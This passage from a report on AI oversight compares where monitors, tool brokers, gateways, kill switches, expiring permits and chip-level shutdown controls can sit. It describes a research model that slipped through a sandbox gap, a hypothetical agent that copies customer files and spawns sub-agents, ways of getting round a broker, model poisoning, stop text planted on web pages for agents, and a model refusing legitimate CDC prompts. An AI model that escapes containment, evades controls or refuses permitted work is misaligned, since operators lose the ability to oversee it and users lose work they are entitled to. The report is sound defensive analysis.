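OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored agents use, though the figure varies widely between tasks. The post does not break this down by stage, but probes use little computing power, which suggests that the investigators account for most of it. The post also gives no rates for false alarms or missed incidents, so outsiders cannot judge how well the monitoring works.

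### OpenShell and Sentry

In September, the chip maker NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which puts controls around the agent rather than inside the model (NVIDIA, 2026). The platform combines OpenShell, open-source software that confines an agent, with Sentry, which watches the agent from separate hardware.

OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox. The operating system's kernel limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and the same limits apply to any program the agent writes or starts. The agent's network traffic must pass through a supervisor, a program that runs outside the agent's workload. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor checks each outgoing request against a policy that blocks anything it does not explicitly allow. For web and Model Context Protocol requests, it can let an agent read from a service but not change it. The supervisor also holds the real passwords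 and adds them to a request only after it passes the checks. It acts as both a tool broker and a network boundary for a single agent.

Another component, the policy prover, uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within the operator's limits. If the policy doesn't, the prover can identify a specific action that would break them.

NVIDIA tested OpenShell by having agents try to gain write access to a protected code repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that the test consisted of ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent changed the code. The test was short, and NVIDIA ran it on its own product, but it is a practical example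 of a rule check blocking a language model's mistaken approval.

The sandbox depends on the kernel of the machine that runs the agent, so a kernel flaw could let the agent escape. In 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in another NVIDIA product that let programs escape from containers, a common kind of sandbox (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia built the AI factory*).

Sentry is meant to keep working if the agent's server is compromised. It runs on BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor (NVIDIA's term is data processing unit, or DPU). In the reference design, the agent runs on one server and reaches the model over the network, and the DPU sits on the only path between them. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, a later post from NVIDIA (2026), explains that a proxy on the DPU inspects traffic in both directions. The post's AI-generated summary adds that the proxy decrypts the traffic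 and checks each request against written policy rules.

Sentry also inspects the memory of the agent's server from the DPU, so it does not have to rely on reports from software that an intruder may have changed. According to the same summary, Sentry's rules can take into account whether the running programs match an approved list. However, the inspection does not record all of the server's activity. According to NVIDIA's documentation for the previous DPU, the inspection software analyses specific snippets of memory.

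Sentry still has no access to the model's activations. The DPU on the agent's server receives the text that the agent and the model exchange. Even a DPU on the model's server would miss much of the computation, because traffic between AI chips in the same rack uses links that do not cross a DPU, according to WWT, a technology reseller.

NVIDIA says that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted that there were few details about what this meant, and that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers. Neither Biometric Update nor Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* cites an independent test, and nobody outside NVIDIA appears to have published one. The claim also doesn't cover the time needed to recognise that an action is wrong, which may be much longer.

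### One request to delete a database

Suppose an engineer at the insurer asks a maintenance agent to delete "claims_test", an unused copy of the claims database. The model mistakenly writes a tool call to delete "claims", the live database. Nobody has attacked the agent, and its account has permission to delete databases. To judge the call properly, a monitor needs information showing that the engineer named a different database and that "claims" is in use.

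**Inside the inference process.** Anthropic trained its probe on weapons and Google trained its probes on cyberattacks, so a routine database command would probably not trigger either. A probe trained on destructive actions might react in time to cut off the tool call. But it might react just as strongly to deleting "claims_test", because the model's activations may contain no information about which database is live.

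A language model running beside the monitored model, on the same host, can compare the engineer's request with the tool call and detect that the names differ. If the engineer had typed the wrong name, the request and the call would match, and this check would miss the error.

A filter at the gateway can make the same comparison and withhold the answer before the harness acts on it. The gateway may also have records showing that this agent has never deleted a live database. But if the harness has shortened a long conversation, the engineer's original request may be missing from the text the gateway receives.

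A filter in the **tool broker** receives the command, the name of the database and the agent's identity. It can look up "claims" in the insurer's inventory, find that it is live and refuse the deletion without considering anybody's intentions, so it also catches the engineer's typing error. It cannot determine whether the engineer meant to delete a live database, so a person should decide that. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a design that requires human approval for every action that changes data or systems. The approval screen should show the engineer's request beside the command and state that the database is live.

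The agent could still bypass the broker's rule by accident. If it writes a clean-up script and asks the broker to run it, the broker may receive only the script's file name, not the deletion command inside. Keeping database passwords out of the sandbox forces that command to go through the broker. The insurer should also check which types of connection its broker can read. OpenShell distinguishes reading from writing in web and tool traffic, but many databases use their own protocols, and the supervisor may only be able to allow or refuse those connections as a whole.

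A firewall at the network boundary registers the agent's command to the database as a permitted connection carrying a small amount of data, much like an address lookup. If the agent and the database are on the same internal network, the command may not cross the boundary at all. The firewall can help if the insurer has given the agent no route to the live database.

**On separate hardware.** A DPU on the path to the model receives the answer that contains the deletion and can apply the broker's rule if it has the insurer's inventory. Memory inspection adds nothing here, because all the approved programs are running normally and the mistake is in the model's text. It would be more useful if an intruder had replaced the harness.

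The tool broker is the best place to stop this deletion, though the checks that read the conversation are more likely to notice the mismatch. An investigator of the kind OpenAI uses could reconstruct the error from the full record, but only after the deletion, when the insurer would already be restoring a backup.

### Dividing the work

Probes belong in the inference process, since the data they read is too bulky to send elsewhere. The mechanism that cuts off an answer partway through belongs there too, because the host produces the answer token by token. The gateway, which sits outside the host, can apply the threshold to a probe's score, keep a record of the scores and withhold any answer that arrives without a score, so that a crashed probe is noticed. This still relies on the host to report the true scores.

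Classifiers that read the whole conversation can run on the host or at the gateway. The gateway is usually the better choice because sending text takes little bandwidth, and a fault on the host is less likely to disable the classifier. A classifier on the host makes sense when the extra network trip would delay every part of an answer.

Permissions, passwords and human approval belong in the tool broker, outside both the model's host and the agent's sandbox. Limits on network routes belong at the boundary or on separate hardware, where they still apply if the agent escapes its sandbox. How much of this the insurer can do depends on who operates each layer. A company that rents access to a model cannot install a probe in it, but it can usually run its own tool broker.

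The kind of harm determines which of these controls matters most. If an agent can delete data or send money, the insurer should start with the broker, because the damaging action has to pass through it. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful in themselves, with no tool call to block, so only a filter that reads the exchange before the user receives the answer can help.

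## Who should run the safety layers when someone else hosts the model?

The insurer can run its own tool broker no matter where the model runs. Who controls the other layers depends on how the insurer gets the model. It can call the developer's service or buy the same model through a cloud company. It can also have a copy installed in a closed network, as some defence ministries do, or download published weights and run them on its own machines.

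| Arrangement | Who can read traffic | Who can change filters | Who updates the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer and customer | Developer; customer for filters it adds | Developer | Developer, for one customer or all of them |
| Cloud company | Customer; cloud company for some models | Cloud company; customer for filters it adds | Developer supplies a version, cloud company installs it | Cloud company; customer for its own use |
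| Closed network | Customer and its contractors | Usually whoever runs the network's machines | Developer supplies a version, customer decides whether to install it | Customer and its contractors |
| Downloaded weights | Host operator | Host operator | Host operator, which may keep or alter any version | Host operator, for its own copy only |

The developer has the most power in the first arrangement and none in the last. When it runs the model in its own service, it can compare traffic from many customers, notice an attack on one of them and update the filter for all. It also handles the insurer's correspondence and can interrupt the insurer's work without asking.

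### Models sold through a cloud company

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from many developers through its cloud service Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and outputs. It could include an activation probe in the software it delivers, but the probe's scores would stay in AWS's accounts.

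AWS runs the built-in abuse checks, which differ from model to model. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and searches it automatically for abuse. AWS staff may read whatever a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. These searches happen offline, so they cannot stop the request that triggers them, but AWS can later suspend a customer that breaks the rules or does not answer its questions. The page mentions one check for child sexual abuse material in images that can block a request immediately.

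Customers cannot use the model without accepting the review. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that prevents AWS from storing any prompts or outputs. If the insurer chooses it, Bedrock rejects its requests to Fable 5, though Claude Opus 4.8 still works because it requires no retention. The insurer's security team can also enforce the setting across the whole company. A few customers can negotiate exemptions, and Anthropic decides who is eligible for them on Claude models. Anthropic therefore influences how AWS monitors its model on Bedrock, even though it cannot read any of the traffic.

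In June 2026, AWS still required customers of certain models to let it share their data with the developer. By October, it had stopped sharing data and reviewed the content itself. One fewer company therefore receives the insurer's letters. The drawback is that the reviewers work for a company that did not train the model, and Anthropic can no longer compare an attack on Bedrock with attacks on its own service unless AWS reports what it finds.

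Customers can add their own filters on Bedrock and remove them later. In 2025, Google let Vertex AI customers adjust or turn off most of the content filters it supplied with its Gemini models, but kept a few fixed, including one for child sexual abuse material. Microsoft turned filters on by default for the OpenAI models in its Foundry service. Customers could change how strict these were, but they needed Microsoft's approval to turn them off. Under a rule like Microsoft's, a company that moderates violent videos can have a filter that blocks its work turned off without every other customer getting the same option.

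### Anthropic and the Department of War

A developer that hands over a model to run in a closed network may have no further contact with it. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Defense Department) went to court over whether Anthropic could still interfere after such a handover.

The Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic and its products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems.

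Under Secretary Emil Michael made the government's technical case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company believed its red lines had been crossed. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors in a "black box controlled by a hostile party". The Department repeated the argument in a March filing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line.

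Anthropic answered with sworn statements, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises. Once Anthropic gives the model to the Department or its main contractor, Anthropic cannot access the model, alter it, shut it down or see the Department's prompts. The deployed model changes only when a new version completely replaces it. The Department and the cloud companies test each version before the Department approves it. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The two red lines were purely contractual, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

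Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. It also denied seeking a role in military decisions. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules* quotes a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of policy, who said the company had offered a clause saying that its licence "does not grant or confer any right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

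The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The Department eventually told the district court that real-time access was not its "true concern". It still feared model poisoning, in which a developer trains a new version to misbehave in ways that are hard to detect.

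The district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had punished the company for public criticism and had not followed the required procedures. It also accepted that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. The evidence for this came from Anthropic's employees, but the Department, which runs the systems, did not contradict it. The judge noted that the Department decides when to install a new version, and that many other suppliers could also try to hide unwanted functions in an update.

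On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a separate case under a different statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The judges wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They had "no quarrel" with the California case's conclusions. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review. For now, the Department can keep removing Claude from its systems.

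The rulings do not contradict each other on the engineering. Anthropic had no live control over Claude inside the Department's systems, but it decided how to train each version it supplied. The Department can guard against a bad update by testing it and keeping the old version, but tests may miss a model deliberately trained to misbehave only in a rare situation. The district court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to interfere or planned to.

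Under this arrangement, Anthropic also could not check whether the Department respected the two red lines, because it had no access to the prompts. It would have to learn of a violation from the Department, a contractor or the press, and could then only object, refuse to supply the next version or end the contract.

### OpenAI's defence agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on the day Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the terms. The Department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI serves them only from the cloud and runs the safety layers itself. It does not supply models without safeguards or install any models on "edge" devices, meaning equipment in the field, such as a drone. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers stay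 involved.

OpenAI says this lets it independently verify that the Department respects OpenAI's red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. It argues that its limits are easier to enforce than those of other developers, which it says had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Department breaks it.

The agreement appears to give OpenAI some of the live influence that the Department said it feared from Anthropic. A company that runs and updates the classifiers can see at least some information about use, and could probably block requests if they pass through the classifiers. OpenAI does not specify what its staff can read, whether its classifiers can block a request, whether the Department can override them, or whether OpenAI could suspend the service during an operation. Without these details, it is unclear whether OpenAI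 has a monitor, a filter or a kill switch.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press published and the district court quoted. He was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic was competing with OpenAI and had just lost its government business. But outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claims, because the classifiers run inside classified systems and OpenAI has published no test results for them.

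OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device, which the agreement does not allow. This restriction rules out a drone that must keep working when its radio link fails. But a weapon with a reliable link could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud. In that case, protection comes from the safety layers and the contract, which prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control.

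### Separate classifiers for downloaded weights

Developers that publish weights give up all of these controls. They can release a better version or warn users about a fault, but they cannot make anyone install the new version or delete the old one. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but the host operator has the weights and can train them out.

A developer can also publish a classifier for host operators to run beside the model. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of such classifiers based on its downloadable gpt-oss models. An operator gives the classifier a written policy and a piece of text. The classifier reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, then returns a verdict. The operator can change the policy without retraining the classifier.

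If the insurer ran gpt-oss on its own servers, it could write a policy that flags any conversation in which a customer asks to change both the address and the bank account for a claim. The gateway would send each conversation to gpt-oss-safeguard and hold back the model's answer until the verdict arrived. If criminals started using a new trick, the insurer could add a sentence to the policy the same day.

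Because gpt-oss-safeguard is itself a language model, it adds delay and uses computing power for every message it reads. For a fixed task, an ordinary classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples may be cheaper and more accurate. When gpt-oss-safeguard is used with gpt-oss, the two may also make the same mistakes because they come from the same model family.

Any operator can remove the classifier by deleting the few lines of gateway code that call it, and the model will still work. The operator could also keep the classifier but give it an empty policy or ignore its output. Special hardware could block decryption of a model's weights unless approved safety software was running, but this does not help when the developer has published the weights unencrypted.

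The same applies when a cloud company hosts downloadable weights. AWS offers the gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard models on Bedrock but exempts them from the retention rule that covers OpenAI's other models. A customer that still disliked this arrangement could download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

Separate classifiers therefore help operators that want them. They can protect the insurer from criminals and from its model's mistakes, but they cannot protect anyone from an insurer that decides to misuse the model.

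### Dividing the duties

Developers have a strong claim to run the safety layers because they know the model best. They can build activation probes for it and have usually studied how attackers get around its safeguards. They are less likely to know what the customer is trying to do. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which studies dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the district court. A deployer that understands the task can spot such false alarms quickly and recognise a harmful action that looks routine to the developer, such as deleting a live claims database.

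Host operators can enforce a decision because they can disconnect a server or refuse to load a new version. A cloud company may know little about the model or the task, but it can still carry out the developer's conditions, as AWS does for Fable 5.

Customers also have reasons to limit outside access. A hospital may be unable to share patient records with a developer, which makes faults harder to diagnose remotely. It also needs the model to keep working, and a developer with a kill switch could interrupt the model by mistake, in a commercial dispute or on a foreign government's orders. The Department of War's complaint about an "operational veto" was an extreme version of this concern.

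These claims conflict less if each safety function goes to a party that has a reason to keep it working. The insurer wants to stop its agent from deleting records or paying a criminal, so it can run those checks itself. It has less reason to maintain a filter against misuse by its own managers, so the developer or the cloud company should run that filter, at least for severe harms such as weapons development. In a closed network, the customer can agree to let an independent inspector read the monitor's scores, which would add some outside oversight without giving the developer a way to interfere. If the weights have been downloaded, an outside party can run the misuse filter only while the host operator cooperates.

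The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides security duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data. One organisation can hold several roles.

Under the code, system operators keep logs of system and user actions and analyse them for unusual behaviour. Developers provide security updates where possible and notify the system operators, who pass the updates on to users. Both developers and operators should monitor the model's internal states where they think this would help them deal with threats. The code is voluntary and gives nobody the legal power to order a shutdown.

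If the insurer buys Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic is the developer, but the insurer and AWS could each count as a system operator for the parts they run. Their contract should therefore specify who keeps which logs, who reads the alerts and who can suspend the service at night. If the insurer instead downloads a model and trains it further on old claims letters, it takes on a developer's duties too, because it has adapted the model. It has to test the new version itself, including whether the extra training weakened the refusals the original developer built in.

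## How does an external kill switch stop a model?

Whoever is authorized to suspend the insurer's service at night also has to choose what to switch off. Suppose the insurer's agent for updating customer records starts copying customers' files to an unknown server at two in the morning. It has written a script that does the copying from its sandbox, and it has started two sub-agents to look for more files. The engineer on call can respond in six ways, which the table lists from narrowest to widest reach.

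| Method | What stops | What continues | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the run | The harness's calls to the model for this run | The script, and sub-agents with runs of their own | Whoever runs the harness |
| Revoke credentials | New logins under the agent's identity | The model, the script and any open sessions | Whoever issued the credentials |
| Block tools and network | Tool calls and the copying | Computation inside the sandbox | Insurer's broker and network staff |
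| Cut the link to the model | New decisions by the agent and its sub-agents | The script, and tools already at work | Whoever runs the gateway, or the developer |
| Scale the service to zero | The model, for every user of the service | Harnesses, scripts, and copies of the model elsewhere | Host operator |
| Remove power | Everything on those machines | Every other machine | Data centre staff |

Here the engineer should depart from the table's order and block the network first, because that ends the copying, and then deal with the agent.

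### Stopping the agent

Ending or pausing a run is the easiest method to undo. OpenAI built a monitor for models that work on long tasks. It reviews the whole course of the work and can pause the session and alert the user, who resumes it if the alarm was false. Since a false alarm causes only a short delay, the monitor can act on fairly weak evidence. To stop the sub-agents and scripts as well, the insurer's engineer needs the harness to keep a running list of them.

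Revoking the agent's credentials also affects the script and the sub-agents if they use the same keys. According to Turner, the UK's NCSC lists four kinds of credential: keys for calling other programs' interfaces, permissions to act for a user in another service, keys for logging in to servers, and sessions that are already open. Deleting a login key from a server prevents new logins but does not close sessions that are already open, and some services accept a signed access token until it expires, even if the issuer has withdrawn it. The NCSC therefore recommends the shortest workable lifetime for credentials.

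It also recommends a separate identity for each agent. If the insurer's agent used a clerk's account, the engineer could not lock out the agent without also locking out the clerk. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should inventory their agents, give each workload an identity on the cloud platform they already use, and revoke its access there when necessary.

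Blocking tools and network routes works no matter which keys the script has. The tool broker refuses further calls, and network staff close the sandbox's connections. They should check that the transfer has ended, because some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections. They should also leave open the route that carries logs to the monitor, or they won't be able to watch the agent when they most need to.

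Some companies sell these steps as a package. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft division. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The security company CrowdStrike sells an AI Kill Switch that terminates an agent where it runs, prevents it from launching again and cuts off its access to the company's network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Blocking relaunches is useful because much software restarts failed programs automatically.

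MuleSoft claims that its kill order works even if the agent tries to evade it, but neither article cites an independent test. These products also work only through accounts, machines and networks that the customer controls, so they cannot stop an agent that an outsider runs elsewhere.

### Cutting the link to the model

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately when they detect an incident or receive a report of one.

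The advice includes cutting the link between agent and model, which is much easier if the operator has also followed the NCSC's recommendation to separate agent execution, supporting infrastructure and inference. For the insurer, this could mean one set of machines for the harness and sandboxes, another for the tool broker, logs and login system, and a third for the model. If the harness and the model share a server, their messages never cross the network, so no firewall rule can interrupt them. The engineer would have to stop one of the programs on a machine that the agent may already have tampered with. With separate machines, she can close the route from this agent to the model while the logs keep arriving and other staff keep using the model.

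The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, so it advises several layers of isolation and regular checks of the settings. It also recommends naming the people responsible for each agent and suggests starting with experiments during office hours, when more people can intervene. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in a separate NCSC statement that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough". Earlier NCSC guidance asked organisations to cover misuse and loss of control in their incident plans, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

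An incident at OpenAI in September shows why such plans matter. An internal research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run then failed to stop automatically, which left staff unsure whether it should have stopped. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

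In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system that can cut research jobs off from the company's models. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains the procedure:

1. Each job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. If the job uses a model as an agent, it also needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run.
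2. Whenever the job asks for model output, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the program that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a researcher or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the engine refuses the request.

The job's own program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model, so OpenAI does not need the job to obey a shutdown instruction. A stop applies to every model and engine that the job uses under the same identifier, but would not by itself end a copying script like the one in the insurer's sandbox, because the script no longer needs the model.

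OpenAI says a job can no longer make progress within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving a stop instruction. That figure excludes the time people take to decide whether to stop a job, which was part of the problem in September. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures for how often it has used the system or how often a false alert led to a stop.

Control Room also cannot stop a model that someone runs without it. OpenAI continually checks for such models, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says its public services have a more centralised design and already have their own means of withdrawing a model in an emergency, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026).

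### Stopping the whole service

A host operator can shut down a model for all users by setting the number of running copies to zero. Kubernetes then removes the inference servers and does not replace them. Many companies also use a tool that compares live settings with a stored configuration file and resets the live settings to match. This tool may bring the servers back unless somebody also changes the file.

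The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 was a service-wide withdrawal, which cuts off every user. The operator does not have to work out which users are dangerous, but harmless users have to find a replacement or wait.

Removing power stops every program on the affected machines, including any that an intruder has hidden from the operating system. It also erases the contents of memory, which investigators may need, and interrupts service for any other customers on the same equipment. Data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the mains supply fails, so staff have to switch off the servers or racks directly. Many servers restart when power returns, so someone has to change that setting or keep them disconnected.

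### Permits that expire

All these methods depend on a stop instruction getting through. An expiring permit removes this weakness, because the model can run only while an outside authority keeps renewing it.

The permit can be a short signed message that names a server or job and gives an expiry time. Before each request, a component such as the gateway checks the signature and compares the expiry time with its own clock. When the permit has expired, the component refuses new requests. The longest possible time between the last renewal and a complete stop is

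permit length + clock error + time to finish current work.

With a 60-second permit, a clock error of up to 5 seconds and 10 seconds to finish current work, the model stops within 75 seconds of the last renewal. If the authority issues that renewal at 12:00:00, the permit expires at 12:01:00. A gateway whose clock is 5 seconds slow accepts requests until 12:01:05, and the last of them finishes by 12:01:15. The model stops even if every stop command is lost, because the authority only has to stop renewing the permit.

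The 10-second allowance is safe only if the gateway cuts off any answer that takes longer. The limit covers only the model's output. A tool that has already received its instructions may need more time, and the insurer has to stop it separately.

However, an outage of the authority eventually stops healthy systems too. For some margin, the gateway can request a renewal well before the permit expires. If it renews a 60-second permit every 20 seconds, it has at least 40 seconds left when an outage begins, or 35 seconds if its clock is 5 seconds fast. It can keep running through any shorter outage if it gets a new permit as soon as the authority returns. The table applies the same assumptions to other permit lengths, with each permit renewed after a third of its lifetime.

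| Permit length | Longest time to a complete stop | Longest outage that healthy systems are sure to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25 seconds | Under 2 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 75 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes 15 seconds | About 6½ minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 15 seconds | About 40 minutes |

An operator can reduce this trade-off by using both a stop command and a permit. The command normally stops the model within seconds, and the permit limits the damage if the command does not arrive. With both in place, a hospital that must avoid interruptions might choose a 10-minute permit. A laboratory testing a model's hacking skills might prefer 60 seconds, because it would lose only some work in an unwanted stop.

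Inference engines need authorisation from Control Room to process requests, and that authorisation expires. They handle too many requests to check each one with Control Room, so they reuse recent answers from a cache, which causes the 35-second delay. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the engines reject all requests until it recovers. OpenAI applied this rule to frontier-model research first and planned to extend it to the rest.

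OpenAI wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero. If it did this by removing the cache, even a momentary fault in Control Room would stop all the research that depends on it. It could instead keep the cache and send stop orders straight to the engines, which would make stops faster without making the system more fragile.

If the permit check runs on the model's host, an administrator there can delete the check or set the clock back. Moving the check to the gateway helps if the host can't receive requests any other way. Some researchers want to build the check into the AI chip.

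### Shutdown in the chip

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, proposed AI chips that need an "operating license" to run. A chip without valid authorisation would stop working, whatever software its owner had installed.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, describes a shutdown module for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. When an outside monitor sends a 64-byte encrypted message, the module disables the GPU or slows it down. The module reads data on its way to the GPU's memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the model can observe. It uses a secret key stored on the chip to confirm that the message is genuine. A counter stops an attacker from recording a message and sending it again.

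Forzani wrote the module in code that specifies a chip's circuits and added it to two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In tests, it recognised genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched state as intended. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, roughly a millionth of a second at the speed of a modern GPU. Forzani estimates that the cryptographic part would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area, so cost and speed seem to be small obstacles. The tests do not show how well a manufactured chip would resist a physical attack in a laboratory.

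Getting the message to the chip is harder, because an intruder who controls the host could discard it. Forzani tried hiding it in ordinary English sentences, so that the GPU would have to run a language model to recover it. Analysis showed that the sentences were statistically odd enough to detect, and that decoding them left a recognisable pattern of activity on the GPU. An intruder who spotted either could try to block the message to keep the chip running. Combining the module with an expiring permit would address this, because blocking messages would then stop the chip.

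The encryption method uses the same secret key to create and check messages. Anyone who extracted the key from a chip could create valid messages for that chip, and if a manufacturer put the same key in many chips, that person could control all of them.

In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed a broader design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. It would put an AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The guarantee processor would monitor how the owner uses the chip and block uses that break agreed rules. A rule could require a current permit or limit the size of a training run. The design is flexible because authorised parties could update the rules without replacing the chip. Governments could use flexHEG to verify an agreement on AI without trusting each other's software.

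### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia rejected kill switches in chips in August 2025, while US lawmakers were considering location checks for exported AI chips and after Chinese regulators had questioned the company about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in a blog post that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness outside the owner's control, and that hackers and hostile states would exploit it. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption scheme of the 1990s that gave the authorities backdoor access and turned out to have security flaws. He did not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them.

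Nvidia had a commercial reason to take this position, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could switch off. But whatever Nvidia's motives, a stolen key or a faulty update could disable hospitals, banks and research centres at the same time.

Supporters of chip controls point out that model weights are easy to copy but advanced chips are not. Only a few companies make these chips, and a large model needs many of them. If somebody steals a model or keeps running it after its developer has withdrawn it, the chips may be the only part that anyone else can still control. According to Axios, CNAS says that versions of these controls already exist but still need hardening against determined attackers, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips include them. Chips already in use would lack the controls unless their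 makers could add them later.

The two sides differ mainly over who should control the switch. Nvidia's Sentry also uses hardware to contain agents, but the customer operates it, which fits Reber's position. A switch that the owner controls would help the insurer with its copying agent, but it wouldn't stop an owner who wants to keep a dangerous model running, which is the case that most concerns supporters of chip licences. Requiring several organisations to approve each shutdown would make abuse less likely, but it would also slow down an emergency stop.

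A licence that lasts long enough to be practical is also a poor emergency control. A chip with a 30-day licence could run for up to 30 days after the authority refused to renew it. That delay might be acceptable for enforcing a treaty, but not for stopping an agent that is already copying files.

### Agents that somebody else runs

A website owner cannot access the harness, host or chips of an agent that visits the site. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether text on a web page could make such an agent stop. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 prompts for harmful tasks such as collecting personal data. They placed the stopping text on the second page each agent visited.

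The best text, found by automated search, immediately stopped an average of 47% of the agents that had not already refused the task. A handwritten instruction stopped 46%. Results ranged widely, and the automated text stopped 98% in its best case. When the agent's own instructions were to ignore such messages, the average fell to 16%.

The texts stopped harmless agents as well. An agent completed 79% of ordinary tasks on the test sites without any stopping text, 22% with the automated text, and less than 1% with the handwritten one. Lee and colleagues also made sure that every agent received the text, which a real site cannot do. The method relies on the agent's cooperation, so it is closer to a stop message than to a kill switch. It may still be useful on a few sensitive pages, such as payment forms, where turning away all agents is acceptable.

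### Testing the switch

Developers have published little about their own shutdown plans. According to the design company ZURB, Guidelight AI Standards graded five AI laboratories on their public plans for containing a model that acts against its maker. OpenAI came first with 3 points out of 5, largely because it had paused work and described the steps. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. The grades cover only published plans, and a laboratory may have a better one that it keeps private. One lawyer suggested that a company might do so because breaking a specific public promise could expose it to a claim of deceptive marketing.

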